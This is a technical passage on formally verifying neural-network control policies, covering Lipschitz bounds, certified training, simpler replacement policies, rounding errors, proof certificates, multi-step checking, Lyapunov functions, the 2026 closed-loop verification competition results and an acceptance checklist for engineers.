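The two-neuron policy, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), shows why this product is loose. The first layer turns a change s in the input into the pair (s, s), which has length √2 · |s|, so the layer's norm is √2. The second layer subtracts one neuron from the other, so it stretches a change most when the neurons move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Its norm is also √2. The product is 2, but the true constant is 1, because the first layer never moves the neurons in opposite directions, as the second layer's worst case requires. In a deep network, such overestimates multiply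 from layer to layer.

Semidefinite methods get tighter limits by using more information about the neurons. Let g₁ and g₂ be the changes in the two neurons' outputs. A ReLU's output never moves against its input or by more than its input, so g₁(s − g₁) and g₂(s − g₂) are never negative. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

(g₁ − g₂)² = s² − (s − g₁ − g₂)² − 2g₁(s − g₁) − 2g₂(s − g₂).

Everything subtracted from s² is zero or positive, so |g₁ − g₂| ≤ |s|. The constant is therefore at most 1, and this bound is exact. The factors that make the equation work here are 2 and 2. For a larger network, a semidefinite solver searches for such factors, but the search becomes slow when the network is large. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) note in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* that CROWN is generally faster and scales to larger networks than verifiers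 based on semidefinite programming.

A grid test alone does not cover the points between grid points, but a known Lipschitz constant also bounds how much the action can change there. If we divide the range of x from −1 to 1 into ten equal cells and run the two-neuron policy at the centre of each, no result exceeds 0.5. No point in a cell is more than 0.1 from the centre, so with a constant of 1 the action is at most 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.6 across the whole range. Proving the same bound with the looser constant of 2 takes 20 cells. For a policy with ten inputs, doubling the constant multiplies the number of cells by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

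### Layers with a chosen constant

A designer can choose a limit on the Lipschitz constant before training and build a network that cannot exceed it, instead of measuring the constant afterwards. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) compares four kinds of layer for this purpose. Each has a constant of at most 1, so scaling a network of these layers by γ limits its constant to γ.

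- Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by the layer's norm.
- An almost orthogonal layer (AOL) rescales the individual columns of the weight table.
- A Cayley layer uses weights that keep the length of every change the same.
- A Sandwich layer limits two sets of weights and the activation between them as one unit, based on the same facts about neurons as the semidefinite method. The individual sets of weights may have norms above 1.

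Barbara and colleagues trained networks with each type to play the video game Pong from images. Scores run from −21 to 21, and an unconstrained network averaged 20.1.

| Chosen constant | Spectral normalisation | AOL | Cayley | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20.2 | −18.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| 10 | −19.4 | −16.9 | 17.8 | 19.5 |
| 20 | −18.7 | −9.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
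| 100 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 |

Spectral normalisation did poorly because the product of norms is a loose bound. With the constant set to 5, the steepest response the researchers could find in the trained network was 1.14, so the policy was far flatter than the limit required. The steepest response they found was 4.16 for the Sandwich network and 738 for the unconstrained network. The results are averages over four training runs per setting. Pong's paddle moves are discrete, so here the constant limits how much the scores of the moves can change but does not bound the change in an action.

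Swinging up and balancing a pendulum is closer to ordinary control. A Sandwich network with a Lipschitz constant of 4 earned a reward of −157, while an unconstrained network earned −153. When the researchers added a delay of 0.1 seconds, the unconstrained policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright, but the limited one could. A constant of 3 hurt performance, because the best policy switches abruptly between pushing left and right.

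The performance lost by limiting a policy's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on how steep the best policy for the task is. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) shows this for a linear system. Tightening the limit made the learned policy more robust but worse in normal operation. Limits above 0.51 had no effect because the best controller already satisfied them.

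Barbara and colleagues point out that a trained Sandwich network can be converted into an ordinary one. The engineer can then run a verifier on the converted network to try to prove a tighter limit for a particular input region than the constant gives for all inputs.

### Penalties for abrupt actions

Much of the work on smooth control adds a penalty to the training objective and leaves the network's structure unchanged. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) compares four such penalties. CAPS penalises differences between consecutive actions, and between the actions for a state and a random nearby state. L2C2 chooses the nearby states according to how far the system moves in one step. Grad-CAPS penalises changes in the rate of change, so it allows actions to change at a steady rate. ASAP, the paper's own method,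 adds a penalty for actions that differ from a prediction made one step earlier.

The table gives their results for two simulated walking robots, trained with a standard algorithm called PPO. A lower smoothness score means steadier actions.

| Penalty | Hopper: return | Hopper: score | Walker: return | Walker: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,902 | 1.709 | 2,654 | 1.764 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.281 | 2,179 | 0.565 |
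| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.344 | 2,014 | 1.686 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.193 | 1,967 | 0.342 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.179 | 3,128 | 0.345 |

The best penalties reduced the score by 80 to 90%. The returns have standard deviations of around 1,000, so most of the differences between them mean little. Smoother control can even improve precision. With ASAP, a simulated robot arm missed its target by an average of 0.62 cm instead of 0.90 cm.

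None of these scores is a change bound, and the penalties apply only to states that came up in training. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) identifies reasons why L2C2 leaves the worst jumps in place. A Lipschitz constant is a maximum, but the L2C2 penalty is an average over a batch of training data. If 999 actions in a batch do not change and one changes by 1, the average change is 0.001. The penalty also stops growing once two actions are very different, so it does almost nothing to reduce the largest jumps. It also gives less weight to nearby states that are further away, and when the policy has many inputs, nearly every random sample counts as far away. The paper's revised penalty removes the limit on growth and puts more weight on the worst cases in each batch. It smoothed the walk of a real four-legged robot and reduced its energy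 use, but it still relies on samples.

Some methods described as "constrained" do not guarantee a limit. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* notes that "Lipschitz-constrained" policies are often trained with a penalty on slopes. A policy trained this way has no proved Lipschitz constant. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) takes its threshold for action changes from the rate limits of an aircraft's actuators and increases the penalty whenever the changes exceed that threshold. This is a sensible way to set the penalty's weight, but it does not impose a hard limit.

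### Training with the verifier's bounds

A more direct approach is to train the network on the quantity the verifier computes. Li and colleagues describe another approach, counterexample-guided training, which searches for inputs that violate the property and continues training on them. This removes known violations, but the resulting network may be no easier to verify.

Certified training uses the computed bounds themselves. A training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects CROWN's bounds and adjust the weights to tighten them. For a change bound, the loss on a piece of the input region would be

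max(0, computed upper limit on a′ − a, minus Δ).

For the two-neuron policy, the computed limit on the change was 0.76, but the true change was at most 0.01. With Δ = 0.1, the loss would be 0.66 even though the policy already satisfies the property. Training would then adjust the network until the computed limit came down. If training stops making progress on a piece of the region, the method splits that piece in two, as in branch and bound.

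For a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, Li and colleagues report that a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training.

Chaudhury and colleagues trained controllers for a simulated wheeled vehicle and a drone in this way. At each training iteration, CROWN computes a box around the positions the vehicle could reach at each time step, and one term of the loss penalises the volume of these boxes. They trained two versions of the wheeled vehicle's controller, with weights of 4 and 0.05 on that term. Sampled trajectories were almost identical, but the boxes were much tighter with the larger weight. A fast verifier can therefore prove more about one network than about another that behaves almost identically. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons for the wheeled vehicle and 24, 48 and 24 for the drone.

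These terms are still penalties, and Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that a trained system may fail to meet its specification. Only a proof about the final weights provides a guarantee. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) use counterexample-guided training and then verify the trained controller with α,β-CROWN. They certified good behaviour despite disturbances over regions up to 78 times larger than those from a method based on matrix inequalities.

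All three works concern the closed loop. Their results are encouraging for change bounds because the same bound computation applies, but they do not show how well the approach works for long sensor histories or wide layers.

### Replacing the network

An engineer can also deploy a simpler policy in place of the network. VIPER, introduced by Bastani and colleagues in 2018, extracts a decision tree from it. Like the search for driving programs, VIPER repeatedly runs its latest tree, records what the network would have done in each state, and fits a new tree. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward.

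Each path through a decision tree is a chain of threshold tests that ends in an action, so a solver can list the tree's cases. To prove a bound on how much the action can change, a solver has to check at most a million pairs of cases for a tree with 1,000 leaves, and each pair is a small set of linear inequalities. But a tree with constant actions is rarely smooth. If it steers 0 up to a track position of 0.1 and −0.3 beyond it, the action jumps by 0.3 when the car crosses that threshold, even if the car barely moves.

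A proof about the tree does not apply to the original network unless the engineer also proves a limit e on the difference between the two policies over the whole region. With that limit, an action bound for the tree would hold for the network once widened by e at each end, and a change bound of Δ would become Δ + 2e. But proving that limit means verifying the network, which is the task that already failed.

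A copy can behave noticeably differently from the network it imitates. Tian, Zhi and colleagues note in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* that extracting a tree from a network does not establish that the two are equivalent. Verma and colleagues' driving programs were slower than the network they imitated and steered far less. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) found in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that copying a network into linear controllers works well only if the network was trained mainly for safety. With more complex goals, copying often fails to produce a controller that they can verify. Even a copy that matches the network on 99% of recorded states may differ completely on the rest, so the engineer has to test the copy separately as a controller.

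### Training the simple policy directly

Tian and colleagues avoid the copying problem by training the simple policy from the start. They divide the state space into boxes and use one linear formula per box. During training, a neural network supplies the coefficients, but its only input is the box, so the coefficients are the same everywhere in that box. After training, the formulas can be read off exactly, so a proof about them also holds for the trained policy.

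The policies needed surprisingly few boxes. Balancing a pole on a cart took 16, compared with 254 when each box had a constant action. A drone with 12 state variables needed only one box, so a single linear formula for each of its three controls reached the required reward. The returns were comparable to those of ordinary networks.

Tian and colleagues report that verification became up to 438 times faster. On the benchmark with the largest speed-up, the closed-loop analysis took 3.29 seconds, compared with 1,443 seconds for an ordinary network of four layers of 200 neurons analysed with Verisig 2.0. For the drone, their method computed 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while two other tools analysing an ordinary network reached their two-hour limit after two steps.

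The action can jump where two boxes meet. Tian and colleagues print the formulas for a small example with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. For positive x₂, they are

π = −0.204 − 1.801 x₁ − 1.868 x₂, if x₁ < 0

π = −0.295 − 1.902 x₁ − 1.944 x₂, if x₁ ≥ 0.

At x₁ = 0, the formulas differ by 0.091 + 0.076 x₂, which is at most 0.24. This is the largest jump between any two neighbouring boxes in the example. For small movements, the policy therefore has a change bound of about 0.24 + 1.94 δ. This is small compared with the policy's action range of about −8 to 7, but making the premise stricter cannot remove the 0.24.

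Sensor histories could require too many boxes. Cutting each of ten inputs in half gives 1,024 boxes, and cutting each into ten parts gives ten billion.

### Programs written by language models

Language models can also write simple policies. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, keep a pool of 16 Python programs. At each step, GPT-4o-mini receives some of the better programs, along with evidence of how they behaved, such as images, and writes a new one. The new program joins the pool if it scores well enough. After 2,000 requests to the model, the best programs performed comparably to PPO on two standard tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving a car around a track. These programs do not imitate a network, so there is no fidelity to measure.

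*Code Evolution for Control* (2026) uses a similar search and describes its compact programs as open to inspection and formal verification. Readable Python can still be hard to verify if it contains loops, products of sensor readings or stored values. The car-racing task also supplies images of 96 by 96 pixels in three colours, or 27,648 inputs. An engineer who wants a proof could hold the language model to a restrictive template, as Verma and colleagues did with their search, and reject programs that break it.

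### A large network behind a limiter, or a small policy with a proof

For a plain action bound or change bound, there is a strong case for keeping the large network. A few lines of code after the network provide the guarantee, so the network's width and number of inputs do not matter. The guarantee also survives retraining, whereas a verifier's proof applies only to one set of weights. The results of Liao and colleagues suggest that the loss in performance can be small if the limit is in place during training. If the steering motor cannot move faster than 0.1 per step, a limiter set to that rate does not restrict the machine any further.

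The same idea works for more than limits on the command. Xiong and Jagannathan put a network behind a shield, a monitor that predicts one step ahead and overrides the network when its action could lead out of a region known to be safe. When the shield overrides the network, it uses simple linear controllers, and only those need verification. This worked on systems with over 800 dimensions, far more inputs than verifiers can handle in a network. The shield requires a model of the physics, and the verification method directly supports only linear models with bounded noise.

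But a limiter can hide a fault without correcting it. In the network whose radio allocation jumped from 3 units to 29, a rate limiter would spread the jump over several steps, but the allocation would still reach 29 if the inputs stayed the same. A smaller policy may let the engineer prove that such a response never occurs, or find it before deployment. The best evidence that a smaller policy can perform nearly as well comes from the work of Tian and colleagues and from the narrower Pensieve network, which earned nearly the same reward and left fewer queries undecided.

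The limiter is the better choice when the property concerns only the size or speed of the command, when the policy reads images or laser scans, or when engineers retrain it often. A smaller policy is worth the effort when the property relates the command to the situation, when the task has few inputs, or when an emergency requires a faster response than any acceptable rate limit allows. For example, adding a rate limiter to the driving network with three layers of 600 neurons immediately guarantees that its steering changes by at most 0.1 per step. However, the limiter cannot guarantee that the car never steers towards the edge of the track while drifting that way. A proof of that property is much more likely to succeed for a policy with a few linear formulas.

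## Checking a proof and knowing what it leaves unproved

Before accepting a supplier's driving policy with a log file that ends in "verified", an engineer has to establish that the verdict is correct for the controller that will run on the vehicle, and that the vehicle needs the proved property.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

The mathematics behind a verifier treats every number as a real number with unlimited precision. A controller typically stores numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, and rounds after every operation. The difference is usually tiny, but it can be large when a network adds numbers of very different sizes. Take this policy, with x from 0 to 1 and C = 16,777,216:

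a = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + C) + C.

Both neurons are on over the whole range, so in exact arithmetic the action is x − (x + C) + C = 0, and a verifier can prove that it never exceeds 0.01. But 32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot store 16,777,217, so at x = 1 the second neuron outputs 16,777,216. The action is then 1 if the software subtracts the second neuron from the first before adding C, and 0 if it adds C to the first neuron before subtracting. The same network file can therefore satisfy the bound on one machine and violate it on another.

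Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but someone can build one deliberately. *No Soundness in the Real World* constructs networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks could mislead every verifier tested. Even if a verifier handles its own rounding perfectly, it bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, and the deployed output can lie outside that bound.

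Rounding in the verifier is another source of error. α,β-CROWN, for example, runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. One quick check is to run the network on many inputs and compare each neuron's value with the limits the verifier computed for it. A value outside its limits means that the verifier has a fault or doesn't match the program that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, has this check built in.

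A margin protects against ordinary rounding. If the deployed output never differs from the exact one by more than e, then proving a limit of U − e in exact arithmetic guarantees that the deployed output is at most U. A bound on the change between two actions needs a margin of 2e because each action may be off by e. Comparing 32-bit and 64-bit outputs on many inputs gives an estimate of e, though not a proved limit. For the policy above, e is at least 1, so no useful margin exists.

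### A stricter rule for counterexamples

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted a counterexample if it met the specification within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem. For example, the two-neuron policy ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) has a largest action of 0.5, so it never reaches 0.50005. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x = 0.5 would count as a counterexample. One tool could prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would have to be accepted under the rules.

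In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. They ran the network on that input with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running neural networks, and checked without tolerance whether the output violated the property. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

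The reference run also rounds its numbers, so the result for a case right at the limit can still depend on the software version. An engineer with a counterexample should run it on the controller's own software and be wary of any limit so tight that rounding changes the answer.

The competition requires much less evidence for a "proved" verdict than for a claimed violation. A tool scores points for a "proved" verdict unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds one.

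### Certificates that another program can check

A separate program can check a proof if the verifier records its steps. For ReLU networks, this record, called a certificate, lists the cases into which the verifier split the problem and gives, for each case, multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction.

For the two-neuron policy and the query a ≥ 0.6, one split is enough. Let h₁ and h₂ be the neurons' outputs. If the first neuron is on, these constraints hold:

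a − h₁ + h₂ = 0, h₁ − x = 0, x − 0.5 − h₂ ≤ 0, 0.6 − a ≤ 0.

Adding all four constraints cancels every variable and leaves 0.1 ≤ 0, which is false. If the first neuron is off, h₁ = 0 and −h₂ ≤ 0 replace the two middle constraints, and the sum is 0.6 ≤ 0. All the multipliers are 1 here, but in general an inequality's multiplier can be any nonnegative number, and an equation's can be any number.

The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything and then redo the additions, which it can do in exact fractions. It needs none of the verifier's search code, where any bugs are likely to be. Marabou has a mode that produces such certificates.

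Certificates can be long, because a proof may take tens of thousands of splits and every final case needs its own contradiction. For verifiers based on bound propagation, a comparable record would list each piece of the input region with the slopes and multipliers used on it. A separate program could then recompute each bound once, without searching for good slopes.

A valid certificate applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so a rounding margin is still needed. The certificate can be valid even if the constraints describe the wrong network or region.

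### The file that was verified and the file that runs

Most controllers surround the network with a few lines of code that scale its inputs and outputs. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for closed-loop verification in which several benchmarks have such code. In one controller, the command is the network's output minus 10, and in two others it is the output times 11. Subtracting 10 shifts the bounds on the action but not the bound on how much it can change. Multiplying by 11 scales both, so a proof that the raw output changes by at most 0.05 only guarantees that the command changes by at most 0.55.

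Input scaling changes the premise in the same way. If the software divides the speed by 100 before passing it to the network, an allowance of 0.02 in the network's units is 2 km/h. It is safest to add the scaling and clipping to the network file as extra layers and verify the combined file. Comparing checksums then shows whether the machine loads the same file that the verifier checked. The competition's spacecraft-docking benchmark includes its scaling in the network file this way.

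Software can guarantee part of the premise by clipping each reading to its proved range before the network receives it. Clipping does not limit how far a reading can move within that range from one step to the next.

Researchers sometimes verify a substitute network because their tool cannot handle the original. Eliyahu and colleagues retrained the congestion controller Aurora with ReLUs because the version of Marabou they used did not support Aurora's tanh functions. The new network earned similar rewards, but a proof about it does not apply to the original. Similarly, a proof about a network does not apply to a version that is compressed or converted after verification.

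### What a change bound permits

Once the verdict is known to be sound, the property itself needs to be examined. A controller with a constant output, such as a policy that never steers, satisfies every bound on how much its output changes, but it can still drive into a wall.

One remedy is to prove a second property that requires the policy to react. The toy driver, for example, steers right by at least 0.32 whenever its track position is above 0.5, and left by at least 0.32 whenever it is below −0.5. No constant policy satisfies both conditions. Meeting both does not show that the car stays on the track, because that also depends on speed, heading and the shape of the road.

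A change bound also applies only while the sensor readings change by no more than its premise allows. Suppose a laser scanner measures a wall at 1 metre, and at the next step the beam reflects off a shiny surface and the scanner returns its maximum range of 5 metres. This jump is far larger than the premise allows, so the policy may respond with any command without violating the bound, even though abrupt commands are most likely when readings jump like this.

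An engineer can measure how much recorded driving the proof covers by counting the steps that satisfy its premise. If 60% do, the proof covers 60% of the recorded driving. For the remaining steps, the engineer needs to prove a separate property whose premise includes faulty readings, or add an unconditional limit such as a rate limiter.

### Checking several steps at once

Properties such as "the car never hits the wall" concern a sequence of actions. Bounded model checking, a method from software and hardware verification, extends the two-copy query to k copies of the network. Let x₁ to xₖ be successive inputs to the policy. The query asks for a sequence in which

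- x₁ is a possible starting input,
- each input can follow from the one before it and the action taken there,
- at least one of the inputs is in a bad state, meaning that the policy does something forbidden there.

If no such sequence exists, nothing bad happens within the first k steps.

Some requirements state that the system must eventually reach a good state. For these, the query looks for a sequence that returns to an earlier input without ever having reached a good state. The system can repeat such a loop forever.

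In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues built Verily, a tool based on this principle, with Marabou as its solver. They checked whether Pensieve, the video streamer, picks high definition when the buffer is full, all recent downloads were fast, and one piece of video is left to play. It did not always do so, and in 55 of the counterexamples it picked the lowest quality. It also failed the opposite test, choosing something better than the lowest quality when the buffer was nearly empty and downloads were slow.

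Verily also searched for a state in which another congestion controller, Custard, would stay at a low sending rate forever despite free capacity. It found none, taking about a minute per query. But the search covered only the simplest kind of loop, in which the input repeats at the next step, and the network was again a ReLU substitute for a tanh original.

Verily's successor, whiRL, checks longer sequences. Eliyahu and colleagues applied it to a version of Aurora with 30 inputs and to a version of Pensieve that always takes its highest-scoring option:

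| Policy | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | in excellent conditions, does not keep the same rate forever | no violation up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | in excellent conditions, eventually raises its rate | violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | under heavy packet loss, lowers its rate at once | violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | under heavy packet loss, eventually lowers its rate | no violation up to k = 8, then timeouts |
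| Pensieve | with fast downloads, eventually leaves the lowest quality | violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | with slow downloads and little buffer, eventually picks the lowest quality | no violation for k from 2 to 8 |

In the second Aurora case, the policy keeps lowering its rate on a perfect connection until it reaches the minimum and stays there. In the first Pensieve case at k = 8, the policy plays a 36-second video almost entirely at the lowest quality, although every download is fast.

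The last row is consistent with Verily's result because the two tests use different requirements. Verily found single moments at which Pensieve chose too high a quality. The whiRL query counts only sequences that start at the beginning of a video and in which Pensieve chooses too high a quality at every step.

"No violation up to k = 8" proves the property only for runs of up to eight steps. Checking the fourth Aurora requirement took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k up to 6, and hours for 7 and 8, and it exceeded the 24-hour limit at 9. A search for loops can also miss violations because, as Eliyahu and colleagues point out, a system can avoid the good states forever without repeating exactly the same input.

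### Induction

A proof by induction covers any number of steps. The engineer looks for an invariant, a condition that holds in every starting state and that every step preserves. If the invariant also excludes the bad states, the system never reaches them.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example of a small recurrent network for which this works well. It reads two inputs between 0 and 1 at each step and updates one memory value z, which starts at 0:

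z_new = ReLU( ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z_old ).

Since x₁ is never negative, x₂ − x₁ is at most x₁ + x₂, so the first inner ReLU never exceeds the second. If z_old is 0, the input to the outer ReLU is therefore at most 0, and z_new is also 0. Since z starts at 0, it remains 0 after every step.

Finding the invariant is the hard part. Hosseini and colleagues try two methods. The first starts from the initial states and adds the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. The second starts from all conceivable states and repeatedly computes where they can go, until every remaining state satisfies the property. Neither method is guaranteed to finish, and they show that no algorithm can settle every question of this unlimited kind.

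The approach was tested on a pole balanced on a moving cart, to check whether the pole's angle stays within a limit forever. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, it proved limits from 4.5 to 18 degrees, each in under 12 seconds. A policy with one layer of 16 neurons failed all of them. With one layer of 32 neurons, some queries timed out at 10,000 seconds. The tests used a piecewise-linear approximation of the real physics equations, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

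### Reachable sets and how their errors grow

A tool can also compute the states that the closed loop can reach, one step at a time, instead of looking for an invariant. The exact set is usually too complicated, so the tool encloses it in a simple shape such as a box and starts the next step from the whole box. Li and colleagues describe how to do this with α,β-CROWN by treating the policy and the physics as one function and bounding its output over the current box at each step. If none of the boxes contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step computed.

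The memory example shows how a loose box at one step makes the next box looser. Interval bounds put the first inner ReLU between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. Because the method treats the two separately, it allows their difference to be as high as 1, so its upper bound on z is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. The true value of z is 0 throughout. The method can therefore prove that z stays at or below 2 for two steps, but not for three.

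Errors can also multiply. Suppose two state variables oscillate together, like the position and speed of a weight on a frictionless spring, and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees. After the first step, an upright square of starting states stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. Each later step rotates the previous box and encloses it in a new one that is √2 times as wide again. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area, even though the real set of states has not grown.

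Hosseini and colleagues measured how soon this becomes a problem in a simulated moon landing, with the lander controlled by a policy with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. They asked whether the lander's angle stays within each of three limits after a given number of steps. Bound propagation alone settled all three queries at one and two steps, one query at three steps, and none from four steps onwards. The remaining queries needed an exact mixed-integer method, which by ten steps took 396 to 553 seconds per query.

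Tools reduce the growth by using shapes that preserve the relations between variables, or by splitting the starting region into pieces and following each one separately. Both methods take more computation, and the proof still covers only the steps computed.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles down, and it does so without following the system through time. It assigns every state x a number V(x), often compared to energy, which is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If the number shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step,

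V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x),

then the system approaches the desired state from every start within the proved region. The verifier only has to check a single step, so no errors are passed from one step to the next.

A proof that holds only inside a box is of no use if the system can leave the box. Li and colleagues therefore choose a level ρ and use the verifier to show that, for every state x in the box, either V(x) is at least ρ, or V shrinks as required and the next state is still in the box. If the system starts in the box with V below ρ, its next state is also in the box with V below ρ, so the same argument applies at every later step.

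The toy driver shows what can go wrong near the target. Assume very simple physics, in which each step moves the car sideways by half the steering command, and let V = p², where p is the track position. To the left of the strip in which the wheel stays straight, the next position is

p − 0.4 (p − 0.1) = 0.6 p + 0.04,

which is smaller than p whenever p is above 0.1. Within 0.1 of the centre, the driver does not steer and V stays the same, so the condition fails there. If the proof leaves out the states within 0.12 of the centre, it succeeds with κ = 0.12. From the edge of the track, the car comes within 0.12 of the centre line in eight steps, and it remains there. Nothing in the proof brings it to the centre itself.

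Proofs often leave out a small area like this. Li and colleagues do so in continuous time, partly because it is hard to design a neural network V that meets all the conditions right at the target. In one discrete-time example, they instead allow a tolerance of one millionth in the decrease condition, with κ = 0.1. Strictly, this proves that V falls to about one hundred-thousandth, not to zero. An engineer should check that the area left out is small enough for the task.

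The method can also allow for disturbances such as gusts of wind. If they add at most ν to V in each step, V stays at or below ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ, because then (1 − κ)ρ + ν ≤ ρ. Engineers similarly use a barrier function for requirements such as not hitting the wall. This function is positive or zero in safe states, and they use the verifier to show that it cannot fall below zero.

All of this requires a suitable V, often a second neural network trained with the controller. The verifier then has to analyse both networks and the physics together.

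### A verified racing car that crashed

Ivanov and colleagues provide a rare example of proving closed-loop safety for a racing car and then driving it. The one-tenth-scale car had to take a right-angled hallway turn at up to 2.4 metres per second, using only laser (lidar) distance measurements. It had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, or 70 commands. The researchers used Verisig, which computes reachable sets for networks with tanh neurons.

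To keep the errors small, the researchers cut the 20-centimetre range of starting positions into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide. For controllers with 21 laser rays and two layers of 64 neurons, each piece took 1.1 to 2.4 hours to check on average. With two layers of 128 neurons, it took 3.8 to 6.4 hours. Verisig succeeded for ten of the twelve controllers with 21 rays.

The limit of about 40 rays mentioned earlier comes from one controller with 41 rays and two layers of 64 neurons. The researchers divided its proof into 100 pieces by starting position. The pieces took 3.3 hours on average, but the researchers stopped two after 24 hours, so the proof does not cover those starting positions. Verification did not finish for the network with 41 rays and layers of 128 neurons, or for any network with 61 rays. Analysing the network took 5% to 20% of the time. Most of the rest went into the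 physics and the laser model, in which a small uncertainty about the car's heading can change which wall a ray hits.

The researchers then drove each of the 21-ray controllers ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions. The ten verified controllers completed 90 of 100 runs without hitting a wall when most of the reflective surfaces were covered, and 64 when they were uncovered. With the surfaces uncovered, one verified controller crashed in all ten of its runs, while one that Verisig had failed to verify completed eight.

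These crashes do not contradict the proofs, which assumed that each ray measures the true distance to a wall. Reflected rays failed to detect nearby walls. When the researchers removed five rays near the turn in simulation, the controller that had crashed ten times was safe in only 24% of runs. The sensor model therefore deserves at least as much attention as the verifier's result when an engineer decides whether to accept a closed-loop proof.

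### Closed-loop tools in 2026

In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. No controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest number of inputs was 12. These are some of the results:

| Task | Controller | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keep a safe distance for 5 s when the car ahead brakes | 5 layers of 20 | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
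| steer a simple vehicle to a target within 10 s | 1 layer of 500 | three tools proved it, in 7 to 11 s |
| bring a drone to a set height and hold it | 3 layers of 64 | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s; JuliaReach undecided |
| avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | CORA in 412 s, CROWN-Reach in 135 s |
| the same task, trained on sets of inputs | 2 layers of 64 | all four tools, in 2 to 33 s |
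| dock a spacecraft below a speed limit | 2 layers of 256 | no proof for the full starting region |

The docking controller has only four inputs, but its speed limit depends non-linearly on distance. In CORA's analysis, simulated runs remained stable while the computed set of reachable states grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach proved the property once the range of starting velocities was halved. Balancing a pole on a cart was also hard to verify, probably because errors can build up over 500 steps, with one command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA verified it for a starting region 40% as wide in each dimension.

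The set of proved and refuted properties is almost the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some tasks. All the controllers read the current state of the system, so the results give little information about policies that read long sensor histories.

Several results depend on how a tool modelled the problem. In a pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement, while immrax found a violation. The benchmark holds each command for 0.05 seconds, but immrax modelled the controller as reacting continuously, so it analysed a different system.

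A collision-avoidance benchmark allowed a more dangerous assumption. The system advises a pilot once per second, and the aircraft must stay apart whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. Some tools could not account for every choice, so the organisers let them assume either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. For one of the starting climb rates, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety with the middle choice but found a near collision with the worst one, so someone who saw only the first result would accept an unsafe controller.

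Summaries can be wrong as well. For a benchmark on the orientation of a rigid body, the competition report lists immrax's result as a violation in the table but describes the property as verified in the text, so an engineer should ask for the log files.

### Acceptance checklist

| Item | What to confirm before accepting |
|---|---|
| Input region | The range of every reading, in the units the network receives, covers recorded data, physical limits and the values that faulty sensors return. At least one input satisfies all the constraints together. |
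| History length | The query uses as many readings per sensor as the deployed policy, and the premise restricts every difference that affects either action. |
| Indexing | A test history with a single spike in the newest reading produces the same action in the query's network and in the controller. |
| Limits | The proved numbers apply to the final command after scaling and clipping, with a margin for rounding. They are tight enough to be useful. |
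| Solver and version | The log names the tool, its version, its settings and its numerical precision, and the checksum of the network file matches the deployed one. |
| Time limit | The log gives the limit per query and the hardware, so that somebody else can repeat the run. |
| Undecided queries | There are none, because a single "unknown" or timeout leaves the property unproved. |
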